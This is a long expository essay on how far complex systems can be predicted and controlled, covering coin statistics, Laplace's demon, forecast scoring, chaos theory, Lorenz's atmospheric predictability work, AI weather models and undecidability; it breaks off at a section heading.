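# The limits of predicting and controlling complex systems whose general direction is known

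## Knowing a system's direction without knowing its outcomes

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will almost surely lie within about two percentage points of 50%, but the next toss is still an even bet. Many larger systems are also predictable overall but not in detail. A forecaster in Europe can be confident that next July will be warmer than next January without knowing whether it will rain on 14 July. Someone who knows where a taxi driver is going may not know which streets he will take. Physicists, computer scientists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked whether the details of such systems could ever become as predictable as the whole, and whether people can control a system that they cannot predict in detail.

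The *general direction* of a system is what someone knows about it at a high level: its averages, the range it stays within, its long-run tendency, or the goal it works towards. A *specific outcome* is a particular state, event or action, described in enough detail that the general direction does not determine it. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states a system passes through from a given start. For the coin, the general direction is the share of heads over many tosses, a specific outcome is the result of the next toss, and the trajectory is the full sequence of heads and tails.

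The share of heads in many tosses of a fair coin can be predicted closely even though no single toss can. Over *n* tosses, the share typically strays from one half by about 1/(2√*n*). For 10,000 tosses that is half a percentage point, and the chance of straying by more than two points is roughly 6 in 100,000. The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times during his internment in the Second World War and counted 5,067 heads, a result that Macmillan's *The idea of probability*, a textbook chapter, reports beside older experiments of the same kind. More tosses would tend to bring the share closer to one half, but they would not help anyone predict the next toss. A forecast of between 48% and 52% heads also barely narrows down the trajectory, since it rules out only about six in every 100,000 of the 2^10,000 possible sequences of heads and tails.

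The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why the regularity appears. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, in English translation 1902), he imagined drawing balls from an urn of white and black balls and putting each one back. The many small causes that favour white on one draw favour black on another. Over a long series their effects cancel, and the share of white balls drawn settles towards the share in the urn. He noted that the operator of a lottery can count on its profits as surely as a farmer on his crops, and he thought the same regularity held for human affairs. He had heard at the Paris post office that the number of letters thrown aside for defective addresses changed little from year to year, although presumably nobody there could have predicted who would write the next one.

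### Determinism and predictability

Laplace believed that even single events follow the laws of nature. A molecule of air, he wrote, follows a path as regular as a planet's orbit, and only human ignorance makes the two look different. He imagined an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could do calculations with all of this information. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace thought humans would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence, so they use probability.

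Laplace used three urns to show that probability depends on what a person knows. One urn holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows nothing more gives a ball drawn from the third urn a one-in-three chance of being black. That chance rises to one in two for someone who knows that the first urn holds white balls, and to certainty for someone who knows that the first two do, although the contents of the third urn are the same in every case.

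The demon passage conflates determinism with predictability. Determinism means that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability is about whether someone can work out what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* traces the confusion from Laplace to Karl Popper, who still defined determinism through prediction in 1982, and concludes that for finite agents inside the world the two have no logical connection. A deterministic system can be impossible to forecast for anyone who cannot measure its starting state well enough. It can also be easy to forecast a system that isn't deterministic. For example, if the laws of nature held without exception apart from a stray particle that popped into existence once in a thousand years somewhere within a thousand light years, determinism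 would be false, but hardly any forecaster would notice.

In the standard physical model, a coin flip is deterministic, and its apparent randomness comes from small differences in the coin's starting position, upward force and spin. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested a refinement of that model. It predicts that if people make the coin wobble as they flip it, the coin spends slightly more time in the air with its original side up, and so lands that way about 51% of the time. Forty-eight people flipped coins 350,757 times. Heads came up in 50.0% of flips, and the coin landed on its starting side in 50.8%. The bias varied considerably between people (one reached 60%) and shrank with practice. So someone who sees which side starts up can predict the toss slightly better than someone who doesn't, though the process is equally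 deterministic for both.

Laplace did not say whether his demon is inside or outside the universe, and part of its power depends on which it is. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) prove that every predictor inside the universe has something it cannot correctly infer, whatever the laws of physics and however fast it computes. The earlier paper claims to refute Laplace only "in a limited sense", and a device that must fail on some question may still answer many others. Here the demon is best treated as an observer outside the system and a standard for measuring other predictors.

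### Prediction comes in degrees

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that prediction is a matter of degree and can be better or worse in its precision, time horizon, scope and confidence. If the temperature turns out to be 14 °C, a forecast of 14.5 °C was better than one of 16 °C. A correct forecast for a day next year achieves more than a correct one for tomorrow, and being able to predict rain in many climates achieves more than being able to predict it only in tropical forests.

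Meteorologists have long had a measure that combines correctness with confidence. The Brier score compares the probability that a forecaster gave to each possible outcome with what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(p_{ij}-E_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *r* is the number of possible outcomes, *p* is the probability given to outcome *j* on occasion *i*, and *E* is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. With two possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, the score ranges from 0 to 2.

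Tabatabaei Ghomi applies it to four imaginary forecasters over ten days, on all of which it rains.

| Forecaster | Days called correctly | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 | 100% | 2 |

The Demon in this example is an unlucky weatherman, not Laplace's demon. Cautious and Bold make the same calls on the same days. Cautious scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32 on a day when he is right and 0.72 on a day when he is wrong, so six right days and four wrong ones average 0.48. Bold scores better on the right days, at 0.02, but 1.62 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.66. A fifth forecaster who says "50% chance of rain" every morning scores 0.5 whatever the weather does, which is only slightly worse than Cautious and better than Bold.

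On the same scale, a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each coin toss scores 0.5 every time. Knowing which side faced up before the toss, and giving that side 50.8%, lowers the expected score to about 0.4999. But a forecaster who is 99.99% confident that between 48% and 52% of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads will score almost exactly 0 nearly every time. Forecasters often gain confidence by giving up precision in this way, and a general direction is usually this kind of prediction, imprecise about particulars and reliable within its limits.

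No scientific forecast is perfect in every respect, because measurements carry noise, computers store a limited number of digits, and small errors add up over time. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore insists that a system is not unpredictable just because nobody can predict it perfectly. Anyone who calls a system unpredictable has to say how precise a forecast they are ruling out and how far ahead.

### What would remove the ignorance

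Some failures of prediction are temporary. In 1456 a comet terrified people across Europe, who took it as a sign of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet returned that year. Laplace cited this history as proof that events seem lawless only until someone finds the law. Predicting the return required a better theory (Newton's gravity), better data (the old sightings) and more calculation, which Clairaut did by hand.

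Ignorance is practical if better data, more computing power or a better theory would remove it. *Structural unpredictability* would remain even with all three. We can tell them apart by asking which of the three, if any, would fix a particular failure to predict.

The three remedies match the powers of Laplace's demon. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's omniscience into exact knowledge of the starting state, the true rule by which the system changes, and unlimited computation. The demon's two apprentices can also compute without limit, but their measurements are imprecise. The Senior Apprentice has the true rule, while the Freshman has one that is slightly wrong.

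Two apprentices, a Senior and a Freshman, forecast the fish population of an imaginary pond each week, as a fraction *r* of the most the pond could hold. The Freshman's rule is that next week's value is 4*r*(1 − *r*). The Senior uses the true rule, which differs from his by at most 0.005 in any one week. Both start with the same 1,024 possible starting values. The Senior soon cannot predict the exact value, but her probabilities remain as good as her measurements allow. The Freshman's probabilities resemble hers after two weeks and after four, but after eight weeks the two forecasts hardly overlap, and he rates as very likely things that do not happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starting points, and almost half of the eight-week forecasts were as bad as that. Better data would not help the Freshman, because his rule soon gives wrong values even from the exact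 starting value.

But by weeks 16 and 32 the two forecasts looked alike again, because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern. The Freshman had the general direction roughly right all along. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this, because similar rules can have different long-run patterns.

In the pond, the remedy is easy to name because the Freshman only needs the true rule. Cases are harder when a remedy exists in theory but no one could ever apply enough of it. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes from the philosopher Mark Bedau the phrase "unpredictable in practice in principle" for phenomena that follow entirely from the behaviour of their parts, but that supposedly no observer could work out except by simulating every step. Whether such a limit counts as structural depends on the standard of prediction and on the observer. A limit for every agent inside the world may not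 be a limit for Laplace's demon, but the agents inside the world are the ones who want to control things.

### From limited prediction to limited control

Arguments that knowledge of a system's direction falls short of control over it tend to share a skeleton:

1. The general direction of the system is compatible with many specific outcomes.
2. No available method narrows them down enough to predict which one will occur.
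3. Full control of an outcome requires predicting it.
4. So knowing the general direction does not give full control.

"Full control" here means the ability to bring about any specific outcome one chooses. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute a premise.

Knowing a system's general direction doesn't tell us its specific outcomes, almost by definition, since a specific outcome is one that the direction leaves open. How much the open outcomes differ depends on the system. For most purposes, it doesn't matter which of the 2^10,000 possible sequences 10,000 coin tosses produce. But a government that knows only that its economy tends to grow may be unable to rule out a depression.

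The proposed sources of unpredictability all bear on premise 2. They include chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially; questions that no single algorithm can answer in every case; processes with no shortcut to their result; and histories in which early accidents determine the outcome. Some writers also include details that nobody can measure and agents more capable than whoever is trying to predict them. Each source has to be checked against the word "available" in that premise. If a method is merely unavailable today, the conclusion describes the present state of science and may stop being true, as it did for comets. The conclusion is permanent only if the unpredictability is structural. The word "enough" also matters, because a source that rules out perfect forecasts may still allow ones good enough to act on.

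Premise 3 is a claim about control, and no result about prediction can establish it. A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature by measuring and correcting, without forecasting the weather outside. Premise 3 is somewhat plausible, since choosing an action for its result seems to require knowing what the result will be, but it would need a separate argument even if every proposed source of unpredictability proved to be structural.

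## Chaos and the forecast horizon

Chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in a system's starting state, is the most familiar reason to think that no method could predict which outcome will occur. The doubling map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 (1.6 without the 1), and then 0.2 again. Starting from 0.2001 gives almost the same numbers at first, but the gap doubles at every step. After twelve steps, the first sequence is back at 0.2 and the second is at 0.6096.

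The reason is easier to see in binary. Doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has just crossed the point. The first digit after the point is 0 if the number is below one half and 1 otherwise. So someone who knows the first twenty binary digits of the starting number, a precision of about one part in a million, can say which half the number falls in at the start and at each of the next nineteen steps. At the twentieth step no known digits are left, and if the remaining digits could be anything, the two halves are equally likely.

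Better data would extend the forecast, but each extra binary digit adds only one more step. A better theory or more computing power would not help, because the rule is already exact and the arithmetic is trivial.

The doubling map still has a known general direction, since almost every starting number spends half its time below one half in the long run. Émile Borel proved an equivalent result in 1909, that almost every number has equal shares of zeros and ones among its binary digits in the long run. The number 1/7 is an exception. It goes to 2/7, then 4/7, then back to 1/7, so it spends two-thirds of its time below one half. But a starting number picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The record of which half the number falls in at each step then looks like a record of coin tosses, although nothing random happens after the start.

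### The price of a longer forecast

The *Lyapunov exponent*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, measures how fast small errors grow. For a map *f* it is

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\ln\left|f'(x_k)\right|$$

where the slope *f*′ is the factor by which the map stretches a tiny gap at the point *x*. The doubling map has a slope of 2 everywhere, so its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A positive exponent means that small errors grow on average, and a negative one means that they shrink.

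An initial error δ₀ grows to roughly δ₀e^(λt) after a time *t*. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of up to Δ, the forecast stops being useful when δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, which gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

This *T* is the *forecast horizon*. If Δ is set near the typical difference between two unrelated states, *T* is the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages.

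Because the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurement, long forecasts require extremely precise measurements. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, however precise the measurement already was. That is about 3.3 steps for the doubling map, or 3.3 days for a system whose errors double every day. In the latter system, extending the horizon by ten days takes about a thousandfold improvement in precision, and extending it by thirty days takes about a billionfold improvement.

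How much chaos limits prediction depends on the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the inner solar system is chaotic, but that errors there take about five million years to grow by a factor of *e* (2.7). An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres in ten million years and to about the Earth's distance from the Sun in a hundred million. The solar system, Laplace's favourite example of regularity, is therefore chaotic too, but errors grow too slowly to affect calendars.

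The formula applies only while errors are small, and it uses an average rate of growth, so some starting states allow longer forecasts than others. It sets no absolute limit, because any finite horizon can be reached by measuring the starting state precisely enough. Laplace's demon, which knows that state exactly, could forecast any distance ahead. Whether chaos of this kind counts as structural unpredictability depends on whether a forecaster can keep improving the precision of the measurements. Sensitivity can also be useful, since it can let someone steer a system with very small pushes.

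### What chaos adds to ordinary measurement error

Errors can also ruin forecasts of systems that aren't chaotic. Suppose a spectator knows a runner's constant speed around a track only to within 1%. After a hundred laps, the spectator cannot say where on the track the runner is. In a 2009 paper, *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, the philosopher Charlotte Werndl asked what kind of unpredictability is specific to chaotic systems and argued that no existing answer had identified it. Exponential growth of errors, for instance, is not enough to set chaotic systems apart. A quantity that simply doubles at every step is not chaotic, yet its error also doubles at every step, staying the same fraction of the total.

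Werndl's own answer uses a property called *mixing*. In a mixing system, what someone learns about the state at one time eventually becomes almost irrelevant to any event later on. In symbols, for any event *A* and any earlier event *B* with a probability above zero,

$$P(A \text{ at time } t \mid B \text{ at time } 0) \to P(A) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

A spectator can infer the runner's speed on lap one thousand from his speed on lap one, so the track is not a mixing system. In the doubling map, knowing the first twenty binary digits of the starting point gives no information about the state at the twentieth step or later.

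This definition describes precisely what chaos takes away from a forecaster. The long-run probability *P*(*A*), on the right-hand side of the formula, is part of the system's general direction, and a forecaster can still use it after the starting measurements have become useless. Werndl's definition doesn't specify how soon they become useless, which is often the main practical question and one that weather forecasters have argued about for sixty years.

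### Lorenz in 1963 and 1969

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reran part of a computer simulation of a simplified atmosphere. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed only three of the six decimals the computer had stored, so 0.506127 became 0.506. The new weather followed the old for a while, but the differences doubled about every four days, and in the second simulated month all resemblance disappeared. This roughly matches the horizon formula, which predicts that an error of one part in 4,000 will take about twelve doublings, or 48 days, to become as large as the number itself.

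Lorenz then looked for the simplest system that behaved this way. His 1963 paper, *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used three equations for a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

Here *x* is the speed at which the fluid turns over, *y* is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and *z* measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the fluid reverses direction at irregular intervals and never settles into a cycle. Lorenz plotted each peak of *z* against the next and found that the points lay almost on a single tent-shaped curve. To explain the behaviour, he analysed an idealised version of that curve, which is closely related to the doubling map. He concluded that nobody could predict the distant future of such a system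 by any method without knowing its present state exactly.

The 1963 system follows the horizon formula, so better measurements always extend the forecast. In 1969 Lorenz argued differently, describing a case in which better measurements eventually stop helping. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts around a building to waves thousands of kilometres long, and small motions change faster than large ones. An error in the small motions soon spoils the forecast of motions twice as large, then of those twice as large again. Observing smaller eddies (swirls of air) delays this process, but each further step down in size adds less time than the one before.

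Whether the delays add up to a finite total depends on how wind energy is shared among eddies of different sizes. Write *k* for the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and suppose that the energy falls off as *k*^(−p). The time an eddy takes to turn over, which is roughly how long its errors take to spread to the next size up, is then proportional to

$$\tau(k)\propto k^{(p-3)/2}$$

For *p* = 5/3, halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by about 0.63. If errors take one day to spread beyond the smallest eddies that a forecaster observes, then observing eddies half as large adds 0.63 of a day to the forecast horizon, and the next two halvings add 0.40 and 0.25. Infinitely many halvings would bring the total to only 2.7 days. For *p* = 3, the turnover time is the same at every size, so each halving adds another day and the horizon has no limit. *Revisiting Lorenz's and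 Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) reviews how the meteorologist Douglas Lilly used turnover times to build a convergent series of this kind.

The real atmosphere has both slopes. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, give a slope near 3 for motions larger than about 400 km and near 5/3 for smaller ones. So the finite limit comes from the small motions. With the values Lorenz chose, a forecaster could predict cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest motions a few weeks ahead.

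People use "butterfly effect" for both of Lorenz's results. Many meteorologists, including Selz and Craig, now use it only for the 1969 argument, and it has that meaning in the rest of this section.

The series does eventually stop, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size the horizon formula should apply again, and better data should extend the forecast by a fixed amount of time, though perhaps only seconds. This makes no practical difference to any real forecaster, because nobody is going to measure every millimetre of the atmosphere. A more serious doubt is that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out friction and the north–south temperature contrasts that drive large storms. Critics have therefore called it unsuitable for quantifying the limit.

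Detailed simulations support the argument better. Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional physics-based model, from starting states that differed by 0.1% of the uncertainty in today's measurements. With a grid fine enough to represent storm clouds directly, the differences (measured by the energy of the winds) grew about 100,000-fold in the first twelve hours. They grew fastest in areas of rain and cloud, then spread outwards and affected the large-scale flow. After about two days, they doubled roughly once a day.

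Selz and Craig then varied the starting error across three orders of magnitude, using coarser versions of ICON because the finest required too much computation. The horizon lengthened steadily until the error reached about a tenth of today's, as the formula predicts. Below that, each further reduction added less time, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. The exact number shouldn't carry much weight, because all of these runs began from the same date in June 2021 and the cut-off for a useful forecast was arbitrary. The important result is the levelling off, which the 1963 kind of chaos would not produce.

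### Where the two-week limit came from

The two-week limit on weather forecasts, which many accounts credit to Lorenz, predates his 1969 paper. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a 2024 history of the early studies, traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled every five days in the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early simulation of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* gives the same origin and adds that Lorenz's 1963 model showed that predictability was finite but did not give a precise limit.

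The 1966 estimate of two weeks was based on errors doubling every five days, which makes them grow about sevenfold over that period. If errors kept growing at that rate, measurements ten times more accurate would more than double the forecast horizon, so the estimate did not imply that better data would stop helping. Modern models give a much shorter doubling time. The two-week figure is still used, but the case for a firm limit now rests on the rapid growth of small-scale errors.

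The limit is also now treated almost as a law of nature. *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025), a set of conference slides, calls it "the predictability speed of light". But estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. Simulations with nearly perfect starting states have put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the errors, has produced skillful forecasts out to about 23 days.

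The horizon also depends on what someone wants to predict. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure refers to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. This height varies smoothly from place to place, and meteorologists use it to follow large weather systems. The range is only one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone, and one to two days for rainfall from storms and storm clusters.

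### Why climate is easier than weather

A variant of the doubling map shows that long-run averages can be predictable despite chaos, even in a changing climate. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a left piece, called "dry", and a right piece, called "wet". At each step, the rule stretches the piece containing the current number to fill the whole interval. The doubling map has its cut at 0.5, and almost every starting number produces a sequence that is dry half the time. If the cut moves to 0.6, almost every starting number produces a sequence that is dry 60% of the time. The exponent falls only from 0.69 to 0.67, so single steps are about as hard to forecast as before, but anyone who knows that the cut has moved can predict the new share of dry steps.

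Climate projections work in a similar way. The seasons depend on how much sunlight reaches each latitude, and a warming trend depends on the composition of the air. Changes in sunlight and air composition alter the rule by which weather develops, and their effect on averages depends little on the initial weather. The starting state of the oceans does matter for years, however, because oceans change slowly. A climate forecast also needs a rule that gets the long-run pattern right, and the Freshman with the fish pond had such a rule only by luck.

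AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, usually in steps of a few hours. Each forecast can serve as the input for the next, so a model can run indefinitely. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of these models for two simulated years each, or 2,920 steps of six hours.

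Most of the runs failed. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after eight or nine days, and GraphCast's did so after nine to sixteen months, depending on the variable. Pangu-Weather's values stayed within bounds, but its seasonal cycle disappeared and it settled into a state that no longer changed. Aurora and SFNO kept a realistic seasonal cycle for almost the whole run.

Lehmann and colleagues then added random noise to the starting weather. For the first few days the noisy runs moved closer to the clean ones, because the models removed part of the noise. After that the runs drifted apart, but in Aurora and SFNO the gap levelled off and the weather stayed realistic. The starting conditions therefore affected the weather on particular days but not the kind of weather. Runs that began from pure noise also diverged, and Aurora recovered realistic weather even from a picture of a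 cat. A check for copying found no sign that the models were replaying stretches of their training data.

The seasons in these runs come from the date, which many AI weather models receive as an input. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora the weather of 1 January 2021 labelled as 1 June, it moved to June weather within days, and when they held the date fixed, the seasons disappeared. A small version of Aurora trained without dates stayed stable but had no seasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a known outside influence can fix a system's general direction while its details diverge, but weaker evidence that these models could predict a changed climate, because the calendar supplied the seasonal cycle.

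### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

The strongest recent challenge to the two-week limit also comes from an AI weather model. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, first released in 2025, Vonich and Hakim (2026) searched for starting states from which GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model, would follow the real atmosphere for longer than two weeks. They did this search already knowing what the weather had done.

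Vonich and Hakim's method relies on neural networks being differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any input would alter the output. They started with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They ran a two-day forecast, compared it with ERA5 for those two days, and calculated which changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They adjusted the starting state slightly in that direction and repeated this many times, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued. They did this for two starting times on every day of 2020, 732 in all, with an optimisation period of 14 days.

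At ten days, forecasts from the adjusted starting states had 86% less error on average than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. The adjustments were typically about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements, so the adjusted states were not obviously implausible.

For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and optimised over 32 days. These forecasts were as accurate at day 15 as ordinary ones were at day 5. They remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard for large-scale forecasts, and kept statistically detectable skill until day 33.

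Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof, meaning that good starting states exist but nobody knows how to find them in advance. In the doubling map, such a proof would be trivial. If you write down a 0 or a 1 for each of thirty steps and read the record as a binary fraction, starting the map at that number reproduces all thirty. This would work just as well for a record of coin tosses. With GraphCast, a match isn't guaranteed, because the model only approximates the atmosphere and the 32-day forecasts had to match about sixty times as many values as Vonich and Hakim could adjust. Their result is therefore not trivial, but it does show that matching past data can be much easier than predicting the future.

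Vonich and Hakim also averaged the adjustments over all 732 cases. The average adjustment strengthened the overturning circulation in the tropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. Forecasters could apply this correction in advance, but adding it to the original starting states reduced the error by only 1–2%. Almost all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which could not be found without knowing what happened next.

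The adjusted states might also have been compensating for errors in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving them to a second AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21% at day four, when the gain was greatest, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some individual forecasts got worse. Part of the gap may arise because Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and accepts only some of the adjusted variables. But a true correction to the estimated state of the weather should improve any good model's forecasts, and much of the improvement in GraphCast did not carry over to Pangu-Weather.

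In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the GraphCast model itself, separately for each of 36 dates. Over ten days, this reduced the forecast error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. A better fit to past weather therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

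Vonich and Hakim next adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The starting state's own contribution to GraphCast's improvement dropped from 79% to 31%. When they allowed a different correction to the model for each forecast day, the error fell by 87%, but by then the method could easily have been fitting the quirks of one sequence of weather. They write that this "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result.

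### Do the AI models leave out the butterfly effect?

A separate objection is that GraphCast might allow long forecasts simply because it leaves out small-scale motions. Vonich and Hakim used a version with a one-degree grid, about 110 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. They accept that their result applies only to large-scale weather. But Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the small motions eventually ruin the large-scale forecast.

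*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that tiny errors in Pangu-Weather grew slowly from the start. Selz and Craig's 2026 study compared six AI models with ICON and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, every tenfold cut in the starting error lengthened the horizon by the same amount, with no sign of levelling off, as the horizon formula predicts. GraphCast showed rapid early growth and a limit of 15 to 17 days, but Selz and Craig traced the growth to rounding errors and other numerical noise. The noise was evenly spread, unlike the growth around rain and cloud in ICON, and it weakened when they ran GraphCast on a different type of processor.

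Newer models that produce a range of forecasts have not clearly solved this. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them from a single starting date. Errors moved from smaller to larger scales, but the rapid early growth did not appear in NeuralGCM, the only model that began with little small-scale error. The other three began with about as much small-scale error as the atmosphere can hold, so that error could not grow rapidly.

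Selz and Craig conclude that the conventional models are more reliable on this question. Vonich and Hakim conclude the opposite, noting that their forecasts followed the real weather and not just another run of the same model. They argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all large-scale predictability within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a good forecast for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the AI models correctly leave out the rapid error growth.

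That inference would be stronger if they had found the starting states without using the later weather. Suppose a cluster of thunderstorms on day three changes the path of a depression on day ten. An optimiser given the day-ten path can adjust the large-scale winds on day zero so that the depression ends up in the right place. The forecast would match the weather for the wrong reason, because the thunderstorms were the real cause. The follow-up study doesn't show that this happened, but it shows that corrections to a starting state can compensate for errors that come from other sources.

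*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI models forecast well without a butterfly effect because of *coarse-graining*, which means replacing a detailed description with one that groups many states together. The training data for AI weather models leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average influence of those motions but not how rapidly errors in them grow.

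Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz 96 equations, using 8 slow variables to represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones to represent small-scale motions. They trained twelve identical networks on data of varying detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In the networks trained on complete data, small errors grew rapidly, much as in the original equations, but the forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

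Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. In the version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time, errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only two days. Taking 24 times as many steps may have caused some of this difference by itself, and the researchers don't claim that the one-hour version has the true butterfly effect. Still, the results suggest that a model's skill at forecasting large-scale weather is weak evidence of whether it contains the process that would limit such forecasts.

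This makes it hard to use GraphCast as evidence against the two-week limit, though the limit isn't certain either. The evidence for it comes largely from physics-based simulations, which have their own errors. Running the adjusted starting states in a detailed physics-based model would be a fairer test than running them in Pangu-Weather, and Vonich and Hakim suggest something similar. A more convincing test would be to find a good starting state before the weather happens. Even if that extended forecasts to thirty days, forecasters would still have only the climate to go on for a date three months away.

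## Undecidable questions and self-defeating predictions

Chaos limits only forecasters who don't know the starting state exactly. Some questions about the future would stay open even for someone who knew the starting state and the rule exactly and could compute for as long as they liked. These questions are *undecidable*, which means that no single algorithm (a mechanical procedure that always finishes) answers every question of the kind correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A program that counts upwards without stopping, for instance, runs forever.

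Alan Turing published a proof in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The usual modern version takes any supposed solution and builds a program on which it fails:

1. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes, outputs either "halts" or "runs forever", and is always right.
2. The text of a program is data like any other, so a program can take its own text as input. H must therefore be right about whether P halts when P's input is P's own text.
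3. Build a new program D, which takes the text of a program P. D runs H to find out whether P halts on its own text, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.
5. The argument works for any H, so no program solves the halting problem.

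If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops. But if it is still running after a billion steps, it might run forever or stop at the next step.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute. Each program computes a function, which assigns an output to every input on which the program halts and nothing to the others. Write φₑ for the function that program *e* computes, and let *C* be any collection of such functions. Rice's theorem states that

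$$\{e : \varphi_e \in C\}\ \text{is decidable only if } C \text{ contains no computable function or all of them.}$$

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on the function computed, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Examples of such properties are whether a program ever outputs zero and whether it gives the right answer on every input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time. An algorithm can check whether a program has more than 100 lines, or whether it halts on a given input within a thousand steps.

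The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that never halts lacks the property, and some program Q has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input *w*, we can write a program P that first runs M on *w* and then, if that finishes, behaves like Q. P has the property if M halts on *w* and lacks it otherwise, so running the checker on P would show whether M halts on *w*. If programs that never halt do have the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation.

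### A computer made of mirrors

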